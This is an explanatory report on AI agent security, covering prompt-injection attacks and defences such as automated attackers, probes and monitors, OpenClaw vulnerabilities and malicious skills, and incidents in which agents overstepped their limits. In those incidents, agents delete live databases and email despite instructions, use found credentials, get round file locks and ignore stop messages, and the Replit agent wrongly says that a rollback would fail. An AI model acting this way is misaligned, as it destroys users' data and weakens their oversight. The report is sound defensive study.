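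This assumes an attacker who keeps targeting the same person, and repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody notices. An attacker who doesn't care whom he robs can send one message each to many people. If 10,000 agents read the messages and 0.2% of the attacks succeed, he can expect about 20 victims. That average holds even if the attacks don't succeed or fail independently, though successes may cluster, with one message working on many agents and most messages working on none.

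If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at a 95% confidence level. For 129 browser scenarios, that upper limit is about 2.3%.

### Training, probes and automated attackers

Developers first try to make the model harder to mislead. OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the attempts that succeed. This automated attacker sends an injection to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again. Outside attackers never see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do. OpenAI then trains the agent's model against the attacks that worked. By December 2025, the automated attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of dozens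 or even hundreds of steps, and OpenAI had given all Atlas users a model trained against the attacks it found.

Monitors run outside the model. Anthropic uses "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In the Shade coding test, probes cut the rate of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to 4. OpenAI is more doubtful about screening inputs, as its remarks on filters show, though it also uses automated monitoring. The two positions are compatible, because a screen that misses a third of otherwise successful attacks is useful alongside other defenses but inadequate on its own.

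In some products, Anthropic adds a second monitor that blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. The combination, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test it with 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested. By the rule above, the true rate for attacks like these could still be about 0.4%, or higher if attempts in the same scenario tended to fail together. In a separate test, auto mode would have blocked 89% of the plainly dangerous commands that researchers inserted into coding sessions, far more than the human testers refused.

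Willison, who had expected a disaster with coding agents in 2026, said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem, but he wanted more independent confirmation first. He also could not see how any version of auto mode would stop an attack through a malicious software package.

### Agents that check strangers' code

Programmers often use code written by strangers, and agent developers advertise their products as a way to check it for security problems. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, showed that text planted in the code could lead agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine during such a check. The agents' existing safeguards did not prevent this.

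Asking an agent to check code for security problems is particularly risky, because the user often already suspects the code. Most of the accountant's mail is harmless, so her agent seldom encounters an attack. Code submitted for a security check may well be hostile, so even a low attack success rate matters more.

The institute concludes that no change to the model can fix the flaw, and it recommends against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It also rejects human supervision as a remedy, because people who must approve one action after another stop paying attention. A single demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed, so it can't settle whether better models and monitors make the risk tolerable. The advice is easier to defend for power stations and military networks, where one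 successful attack could be catastrophic, than for every programmer's laptop. Applied strictly, it would rule out the accountant's local agent, which reads strangers' mail and has access to the command line.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

OpenAI also designs for cases where the manipulation works. Its engineers look for a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous under that influence. Safe Url, one of the resulting tools, tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

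Safe Url has to detect a leak to stop it. Lockdown Mode depends less on detection because it limits or switches off the features through which data could leave. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reported in February that several of OpenAI's plans for organisations already had Lockdown Mode. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones. Of the trifecta, it removes the route by which data leaves, but planted text can still reach the model, so an injection in an uploaded file can still distort an answer.

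Willison approved of Lockdown Mode because its restrictions are fixed rules that don't depend on an AI model's judgment, so a cleverly worded message can't change them. He also inferred that if some users need it, ChatGPT's normal settings do not give robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at elevated risk because of their job or their data, and acknowledges that it removes some functionality. The accountant might well belong to that group because of her clients. But much of the work she wants an agent to do involves sending things to other people, which such a mode restricts.

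Atlas has a milder option, a logged-out mode in which the agent browses without being signed in to the user's accounts. OpenAI recommends it whenever a task doesn't require signing in. Another control, Watch Mode, is meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looks away. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a bank's website in October 2025, the agent kept working after he switched to another program, as he recounts in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

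OpenAI also asks users to give narrow instructions. A broad instruction such as "Review my emails and take whatever action is needed" leaves more room for a planted request than a specific task does. The advice is sensible, but users who follow it give up some of the independence OpenAI advertises.

### The dispute over 99 per cent

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which no society has eliminated and most people live with. It wants users eventually to trust an agent with their browser as they would trust a competent, security-aware colleague. On this view, a defence succeeds if it stops most attacks and limits the damage from the rest. The same view underlies OpenAI's comparison of an agent to a customer-service worker.

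Willison rejected the first half of that in 2025, in his reply to Stuckey and elsewhere. In application security, he wrote, "99% is a failing grade". If one attack in a hundred gets through, a motivated attacker will look for it and reuse it. He made the same objection to an article in The Economist that recommended building AI systems as Victorian engineers built bridges, with enough spare strength to allow for bad iron. Flaws in iron occur at random, but attackers choose which weaknesses to exploit. He also pointed out that an agent, unlike a friend, faces no social consequences for misusing your browser.

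OpenAI and Willison agree in part, since OpenAI accepts that some attacks will succeed and Willison praised Lockdown Mode. They differ over how much to rely on a model's own resistance to attacks. Willison gives it little weight and would instead deny the agent dangerous combinations of access. OpenAI treats it as the first of several layers of defense, and says the model refused in most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of.

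The newer measurements weaken the claim that an attacker will always find a weakness. Shade failed in 27 of the 40 coding scenarios, even with 200 attempts at each and the probes switched off. But attacks that succeed against a strong model tend to work against other models too. The 44 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the 2025 contest, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the others, depending on the model.

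How good a defence has to be also depends on how much harm a failure would do. If planted text makes the accountant's agent file a letter in the wrong folder, she can move it, and 99% is probably good enough. If it makes the agent send a payment, the bank can sometimes recall it. But if a stranger gets copies of thirty clients' passports, she has no way to get them back, so Willison's standard is the right one for those files.

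## Software flaws and malicious add-ons

An attacker can exploit a vulnerability, which is a mistake in the code around the model, without having to mislead the model itself. Programmers can fix a vulnerability by correcting particular lines of code and issuing a new version, whereas prompt injection leaves no faulty line to correct. Most publicly known vulnerabilities get a severity score out of 10 and a number in the CVE list, a catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE. Users can look up the number to check whether their version has the flaw.

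OpenClaw is the best-documented case, because its code is public and many people have searched it for flaws.

### Why an old kind of flaw does more damage in an agent

Most of OpenClaw's flaws are familiar ones, such as a missing login check or a poorly protected file. A flaw that let an attacker take over a PDF reader would also be serious, because on most desktop computers that program can open nearly all the user's files. But an agent also holds multiple logins, is designed to use the command line, and runs unattended.

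Attackers can also steal the logins an agent stores. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* describes a case, documented by the security firm Hudson Rock, in which password-stealing malware took a victim's entire OpenClaw configuration file. Such a file holds keys and tokens for every service the agent connects to, so the thief can run a working copy of the agent under the victim's identity.

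Intruders are also harder to notice. The data-security company Cyera warns in *Claw Chain* (2026) that an attack carried out through an agent looks like normal agent behaviour to conventional security tools. Cyera sells a product meant to detect such attacks, but its point is fair, because an agent that opens client folders all day is unlikely to set off an alarm by opening one more.

MITRE (2026) investigated four OpenClaw cases from late January and early February. In one, a researcher found hundreds of control panels open to the internet and used them to get into connected accounts. The others involved a poisoned add-on, a link that took over the computer of anyone who clicked it, and a web page whose hidden instructions stayed in the agent's memory and let an outsider keep sending it commands. MITRE gives a CVE number only for the link attack. It concludes that the most dangerous attacks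 may rely less on bugs than on abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy. Security researchers carried out all four attacks, but MITRE lists malicious add-ons among the methods used in real attacks.

### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines all 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. An advisory describes a flaw in a program and usually names the version that fixes it. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the developers were still adding the earlier fixes, and 247 more came by mid-April. The researchers sorted the advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw.

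| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which passes messages between the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to chat services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Check on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools for files, browser and commands | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Add-ons and their distribution | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Operating system, model supplier, links between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

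They also marked the stages of an attack at which an intruder could use each part, from getting hostile material in to doing the final damage. Anyone who controls the gateway can reach everything it connects, and it had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

Many of the chat flaws came from the same mistake in how OpenClaw identified people. An owner can list the people allowed to give the agent orders. In the flaws described by 13 advisories, the program recognised those people by a display name or username, which somebody else could adopt, when it should have used the permanent account number. Programmers wrote the connection to each chat service separately and repeated the error. OpenClaw's own tests confirmed that matching by name worked, but not that it was safe. Programmers fixed the error mostly by deleting code.

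The check on commands failed because it compared a command's wording with a list of approved commands, but a computer can interpret the same wording in ways the check did not account for. The developers fixed three such gaps within three days in February. The sandbox relied on the default settings of Docker, the software that provided it, and did not stop anyone from changing them to unsafe ones. Fixing this added 691 lines of code and removed 6.

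Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of this to one design pattern, in which OpenClaw determines whom to trust separately in each of its parts. Three flaws in and around the gateway, none rated critical, together let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Fixing one part at a time can miss such combinations.

Few advisories concern text that the model reads, but prompt injection may still be common. People file advisories about flaws a programmer can fix, so most successful injections probably never lead to one.

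The number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look for them. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, says his company's AI system found 15 in a couple of weeks, and that very few people had been auditing the program. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* cites an audit from late January that listed 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical. The 512 and the 470 come from separate exercises and probably overlap, so adding them would probably count some vulnerabilities twice.

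### What users and developers reported

Advisories mostly describe code. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, October 2026) is a study of what happens when people install and use OpenClaw, based on Reddit posts and the project's public GitHub issues. The researchers collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and used two language models to find those about security. Both models flagged 1,218 posts, of which human reviewers kept 162. The reviewers also kept 180 of the 358 GitHub issues labelled as security matters.

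Two people then classified each report using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of the kinds of mistake found in software, and a third settled disagreements. One report could contain several weaknesses. The result was 521 instances of 59 types, which the researchers grouped into eight clusters:

- access, such as missing logins and agents acting beyond their permissions (184 instances, or 35.3%);
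- exposure of private data (96, or 18.4%);
- injection, including planted instructions and badly checked input (87, or 16.7%);
- execution of untrusted code, often from add-ons (61, or 11.7%);
- poorly protected passwords and keys (35, or 6.7%);
- network weaknesses (22, or 4.2%);
- runaway use of resources (18, or 3.5%);
- missing logs, alerts or approvals (18, or 3.5%).

The agent can cause problems without an attacker. One user complained that it had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and in six hours used about two million tokens, the units of text by which model suppliers charge.

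Akhond and colleagues treat these as reports of concerns and do not claim that each one is a confirmed vulnerability. They call their counts a lower bound. They found no relevant posts among 200 they checked that both models had rejected, but by the 3/n rule, up to 1.5% of the rejected posts could still be relevant. In a collection this large, that could be a few hundred posts, more than the 162 they kept.

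Neither study measures how often users were harmed. An advisory can describe a flaw that nobody exploited, and a Reddit post can describe a fear or a mistake in someone's settings. People who lost data without noticing will not have posted about it.

The counts cannot show that rival products are safer either. Anyone can read OpenClaw's code and file an advisory, but a cloud agent's provider can fix a flaw on its own machines without telling anyone. IBM's testers found poor isolation in both proprietary products they examined, so having few published advisories is weak evidence that a product's code is sound. A fair comparison would need the same testers to spend the same effort on each product.

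### One click, and installations open to the internet

The link in MITRE's investigation exploited a flaw, CVE-2026-25253. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Allows Hackers to Hijack OpenClaw AI Assistant* explains that an attacker could obtain the token that controls a user's OpenClaw by getting the user to visit a malicious website. With the token, the attacker could turn off the approval prompts, leave the sandbox and run commands on the computer. Running OpenClaw only on a private machine did not prevent the attack, because the user's own browser made the connection.

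OpenClaw version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw. MITRE then published the official record, *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), on 1 February with a severity score of 8.8. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note that a demonstration of the attack existed, and recorded no real attacks. But The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* reports that since at least February, attackers have been targeting known flaws in versions before 2026.1.30.

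Some owners made break-ins easier by letting the whole internet reach their agent. OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. However, OpenClaw also trusted any connection that appeared to be local, and some network setups made outside connections look local. Kaspersky describes how the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used such openings to obtain keys and months of chat histories. He could also send messages as the user and run commands as administrator.

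Estimates of how many OpenClaw installations were reachable from the internet vary widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found about 1,000 at first and more than 21,000 less than a week later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that the security-rating firm SecurityScorecard had found 40,214. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* later reported that the firm's count had passed 135,000.

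| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Installations found |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | A researcher cited by Kaspersky | nearly 1,000, all without a login |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| By February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, then more than 135,000 |
| May | Shodan, cited by Cyera | about 65,000 |
| May | ZoomEye, cited by Cyera | about 180,000 |

Most of the installations that Censys found still required a token, so strangers could see them but not use them. The nearly 1,000 in the top row had no such protection. Shodan and ZoomEye are search engines for internet-connected devices, and each recognises programs in its own way. Both scan the same internet, so adding their figures would count many installations twice. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* gives a range of 65,000 to 180,000. The Next Web reports that OpenClaw has more than 3.2 million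 users. If each user had one installation, even the higher figure would be only about 6% of all installations.

SecurityScorecard's percentages also differ. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of the installations were vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. Infosecurity Magazine also says attackers could completely take over 12,812 of the 40,214 installations, or 32%. The 35.4% figure therefore probably refers to complete takeover and the 63% figure to any known weakness.

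### Four flaws that worked together

In April 2026 Cyera told OpenClaw's developers about four more flaws, and it published them on 15 May. An attacker first needed a foothold inside the sandbox, for example through a malicious add-on or planted text. From there, the flaws allowed him to:

- read files outside the sandbox;
- obtain stored keys and passwords through a command that looked safe when OpenClaw checked it;
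- pose as the agent's owner, because OpenClaw believed a program that claimed to be the owner;
- write files outside the sandbox and so keep control of the computer.

Version 2026.4.22 fixed all four flaws. To stop programs from posing as the owner, OpenClaw now issues separate tokens to owners and non-owners and uses the token to identify who is making a request. Cyera also advised users to replace every key and password the agent could reach, because the update could not recover anything already stolen.

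Cyera rates the file-writing flaw at 9.6, but The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) lists both 9.6 and 6.3. The lower score may better reflect the risk to someone who installs no add-ons and lets the agent read little from strangers. The accountant's agent reads strangers' mail all day, so gaining a foothold is the easier part of an attack to imagine.

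### The add-on market

An attacker can persuade the user to install malicious code instead of looking for a flaw in the software. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the harm comes through a component that the user or developer got from someone else.

OpenClaw's users share skills through a public catalogue called ClawHub, and the agent can find and install them by itself. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that OpenClaw adds a skill's written instructions to the text the model reads and gives them the same standing as the owner's instructions. OpenClaw did not verify digital signatures when installing skills, so it could not confirm who had written a skill or whether someone had altered it. According to Kaspersky, ClawHub did not moderate uploads at the beginning of February.

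Criminals quickly began using skills to spread malware. One skill that Suwansathit and colleagues examined was presented as a tool for fetching share prices, but it had no financial functions. Its instructions listed a helper program as a requirement, and the agent, as a trusted assistant, passed this on to the user. The helper was malware, and because the user installed it by hand, OpenClaw's checks on the agent's commands were never triggered.

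A skill's popularity did not show that it was safe. Cisco's researchers found that a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which someone had artificially pushed to the top of the catalogue, secretly sent users' data to an outside server. In the demonstration that MITRE investigated, a poisoned skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

Counts of bad skills seem to conflict because each firm counted different things. The table includes figures from Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* and DoNews' Chinese news brief *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*.

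| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Malicious skills published on ClawHub and GitHub, 27 January to 1 February | more than 230 |
| Koi Security, cited by The Next Web | Malicious skills on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 |
| Cyera | Skills that download unsigned, password-protected programs | 179 |
| Cisco, cited by TechRadar | Skills on several platforms with at least one vulnerability | 26% of 31,000 |
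| Manifold Security, cited by DoNews | Skills on ClawHub posing as official ones | 23 of 1,508 |

Only Kaspersky's and Koi's figures count malicious skills, and they probably overlap. Koi found that about 12% of the skills it checked were malicious, a very high rate for any software catalogue. Cisco's 26% includes legitimate skills with careless mistakes. Cyera's 179 skills all involve password-protected files, which is suspicious because a password can keep scanners from looking inside, but a few of the skills may be harmless.

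Manifold found no evidence of malicious code in the 23 impostors. Their publishers had used names beginning with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/". Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, treats this practice as a supply-chain risk. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June, removed the impostors within two days and gave brands a way to claim their names. These changes make it harder to pose as OpenClaw, but attackers can still publish under invented names. A week later, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported several new malicious skills, two of which stole data from Macs.

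A skill can also change after people trust it. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found attackers who copied existing AI skills and later added code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times, though that does not show how many people lost anything or used OpenClaw. Checking a skill only when it is first uploaded would not catch this. The marketplace would have to check every update, and users would have to avoid installing updates automatically.

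TechRadar advises people to read a skill's code before installing it, which is not realistic for most accountants. A Reddit user quoted by Akhond and colleagues had a simpler rule: "Create your own skills. Don't trust anything on that store." Creating a skill can be practical because it can consist of plain written instructions. The accountant could describe her filing rules in a page of English without installing anyone else's code.

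### Where OpenClaw stood in late 2026

OpenClaw 2.0 came out in August 2026 with a simpler installation and a new sandbox for untrusted code. The sandbox was off by default, and a new store for passwords and keys kept them unencrypted on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). Easier installation attracts people who know less about security, and they are the least likely to find the setting that turns on the sandbox.

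OpenClaw's code seems to be improving. In September OpenClaw published an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. None was critical, 2 were of high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the developers fixed everything that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. In April, the gateway alone had accounted for seven critical advisories. The comparison only suggests progress, because the audit came from one firm and the advisories came from many people.

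The audit was part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme in which security engineers check reported flaws and help open-source projects fix them. OpenAI has an interest in a good result, because it employs OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and promised to support the foundation that now looks after OpenClaw. Still, the auditors found some of the same weaknesses as earlier researchers, including cases where OpenClaw checked one thing and then acted on another. They also found that it needed to recheck permissions during long tasks, because a running job might otherwise keep using a permission after the accountant had withdrawn it.

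In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still described the program as very useful but a major security challenge. Fixes also help only the users who install them. In its article on Cyera's four flaws, The Next Web reported that a significant share of users were running old versions. The accountant has to update her local agent herself. If she had installed OpenClaw in mid-January and never updated it, one link in a client's email could still give a stranger control of the agent.

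## Damage done by the agent without an attacker

Updating OpenClaw would protect the accountant from that link, but she could still lose her clients' files without an attacker. For example, she might ask her agent to tidy a client's folder, and it might delete last year's bank statements, which she wanted to keep. The agent would have valid permission to delete them.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call such actions "overeager". By their definition, the user makes a harmless request that the agent could complete without overstepping, but the agent also changes something without authority or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive. The agent may well complete the request too. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish this from sabotage because the agent is still pursuing the user's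 goal.

Four causes come up repeatedly, and one incident can involve several:

- The agent loses or misreads an instruction.
- It acts on a wrong belief about the system, for example that a test copy is separate from the live one.
- It meets an obstacle, such as a locked file or a rejected password, and works around it without asking.
- The request is ambiguous, and the agent picks a reading the user would have rejected.

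*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) gives an example of an ambiguous request. A user asked for an email reminding students about unpaid tuition, with "any supporting finance documents for context", and the agent attached a record showing every student's payment status. The accountant could easily word a reminder about overdue invoices the same way.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's agent, which builds applications from plain-English requests. According to Fortune, the project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. It deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

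The agent then wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on records that still existed.

Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live database. He called this "unacceptable" and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode. The separation is probably the most important of these. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the agent's permissions still let it change the live data. Neither man's account establishes why the agent did not follow the instruction.

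### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the agent started deleting emails from her real one. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but not whether she recovered any.

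Yue blamed compaction. When a long session nears the limit of the model's short-term memory, the agent's software has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said the summary left out her instruction to wait. She had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed some. The account is based on her posts and a screenshot, and the article includes no reply from OpenClaw's developers.

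Her explanation is plausible, because researchers have since reproduced the effect. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and a similar instruction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted message told it to continue, it deleted mail without approval in 30 of the sessions. This happened in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction and in 2 of the 25 where the summary included it.

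Repeating the instruction right after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued because some summaries had also changed the task. One summary had changed "suggest what to delete" to deleting promotional mail and spam.

Stronger models lose instructions as well. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming jobs with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often work out the goal again from the files it has produced, but a prohibition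 may exist only in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues stored such instructions separately and added them to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. A user can do something similar by keeping standing rules in a file that the agent reads each time. Withholding the permission is safer still, because if the accountant's agent has no right to delete mail, it can't do so even when a summary drops her instruction not to.

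### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

On Friday 24 April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the agent, Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a version of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a login problem. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, with no request for confirmation.

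The backups appeared to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars from firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

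Railway recovered the data after Crane wrote his account. He posted about the recovery, apparently a full one, on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the recovery and concedes several weaknesses in the company's service. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and Anthropic had not answered Live Science's questions when *I violated every principle I was given* appeared.

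Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been narrower. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains, says every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane's token had access to the whole account. Even a narrower token might not have prevented the loss. Abdelwahab says project tokens restrict where a program can act but not what it can do there, so a token for managing the live system's domains could presumably still have deleted its database.

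They also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Either way, the rental firms had to run on old records until Railway restored the data.

### What made these mistakes costly

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its interface for programs carried out deletions immediately. An agent that uses such an interface can miss safeguards designed for human users. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface for programs. Delays work well for deletions, but a disclosure is harder to undo. If the accountant's agent emails one client's payslips to another, the recipient may have read them before she notices the mistake.

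The Cursor agent's task was in staging, but a key to the live system was on the same disk. An agent's real permissions include those of every key it can find, whatever its task. This is one reason to give an agent its own user account, with no access to the folders where other programs keep their keys.

Backups are much less useful if the same login can delete both the backups and the originals. The accountant may think of her cloud storage as a backup, but if it copies changes from her laptop, it will copy deletions too. Many services keep deleted files for a few weeks, which helps unless the agent can also empty the bin. An external disk that she unplugs after each backup is a cruder method, but it is safer.

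Yue's messages from her phone did not stop her agent. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly admitted a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to enforce such limits. A stop message in a chat may be only more text for the model to interpret, whereas shutting down the program stops the agent whatever the model does. With a cloud agent, the user may have to disconnect each account instead. Neither step would have helped PocketOS, because nobody could have reacted within nine seconds.

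### How often agents overstep in tests

Qu and colleagues ran coding agents about 7,500 times on 500 harmless tasks that offered chances to overstep. One task was to clean up a folder that contained rubbish and the only copy of some important passwords. They ran three of the models in all four agents, with separate permission checks switched off. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent overstepped.

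| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same Claude model overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Asking did not seem to stop OpenHands from finishing its work. It completed 74.8% of tasks and the other agents between 69.9% and 73.5%, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. The overstepping rates are probably somewhat too high for all four agents, because about a quarter of the alarms were false when a person rechecked 50 verdicts. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

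Telling the agent where its authority ends also helps. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped 3.9% of the time when the request spelled out what the user had agreed to and 15.8% when it did not. The size of this effect is uncertain. For GLM-4.6, it was 17.1 percentage points in the smaller set but only 2.6 in a more varied one.

*SNARE* (2026), a related test of 20 combinations of agent and model, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Its scenarios were also designed to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

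In November 2026, Lim and Neo tested agents under conditions closer to ordinary work. They had Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each continue 100 real coding sessions from a point partway through. Another model played the user and supplied the results of the agents' commands. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 means the least overreach, the three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53. About seven in ten continuations scored 1.

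The averages combine situations with very different results. When the file an agent needed to edit was locked, the models tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. They may have taken the lock for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against changing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then made no attempts in 100 sessions each, though the true rate could still be about 3%. Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions. In one session, it called the rule a hard constraint in its reasoning, then concluded that it needed a way around it. Yang and colleagues had seen a similar habit in models that switched to broader tools after a narrow one failed.

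In one scenario, which resembled the Railway incident, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. The rate was higher among agents that found the login, since some never came across it. Before one switch, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote, "switching accounts might be risky. Let me just try switching accounts."

The models also edited files when the user only asked questions. Kimi K3 did so in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these edits affected only comments or notes, but an agent might also reorganise a client's folder when the accountant just asked why it was such a mess.

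*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 150 programming tasks to measure how often agents finish a job but do damage along the way. The models completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm the researchers were looking for. In one task, the agent had to add one file's contents to another with a script that would not add them twice if someone ran it again. The agent prevented the duplication by emptying the first file. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task but caused the harm in 51% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 56% and the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 72%.

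These figures do not measure how often agents cause harm in normal use, because Chen and colleagues reworded ordinary tasks until a weaker model did damage, then kept the clearest examples. But the stronger models often made the same mistakes, and a user who checked only whether the job was done would have missed them.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

A well-documented incident proves that a harm can happen outside a laboratory and may reveal which safeguard was missing. Railway, for example, added its delay within days of Crane's post. Incident reports are much less useful for estimating how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carry out in total.

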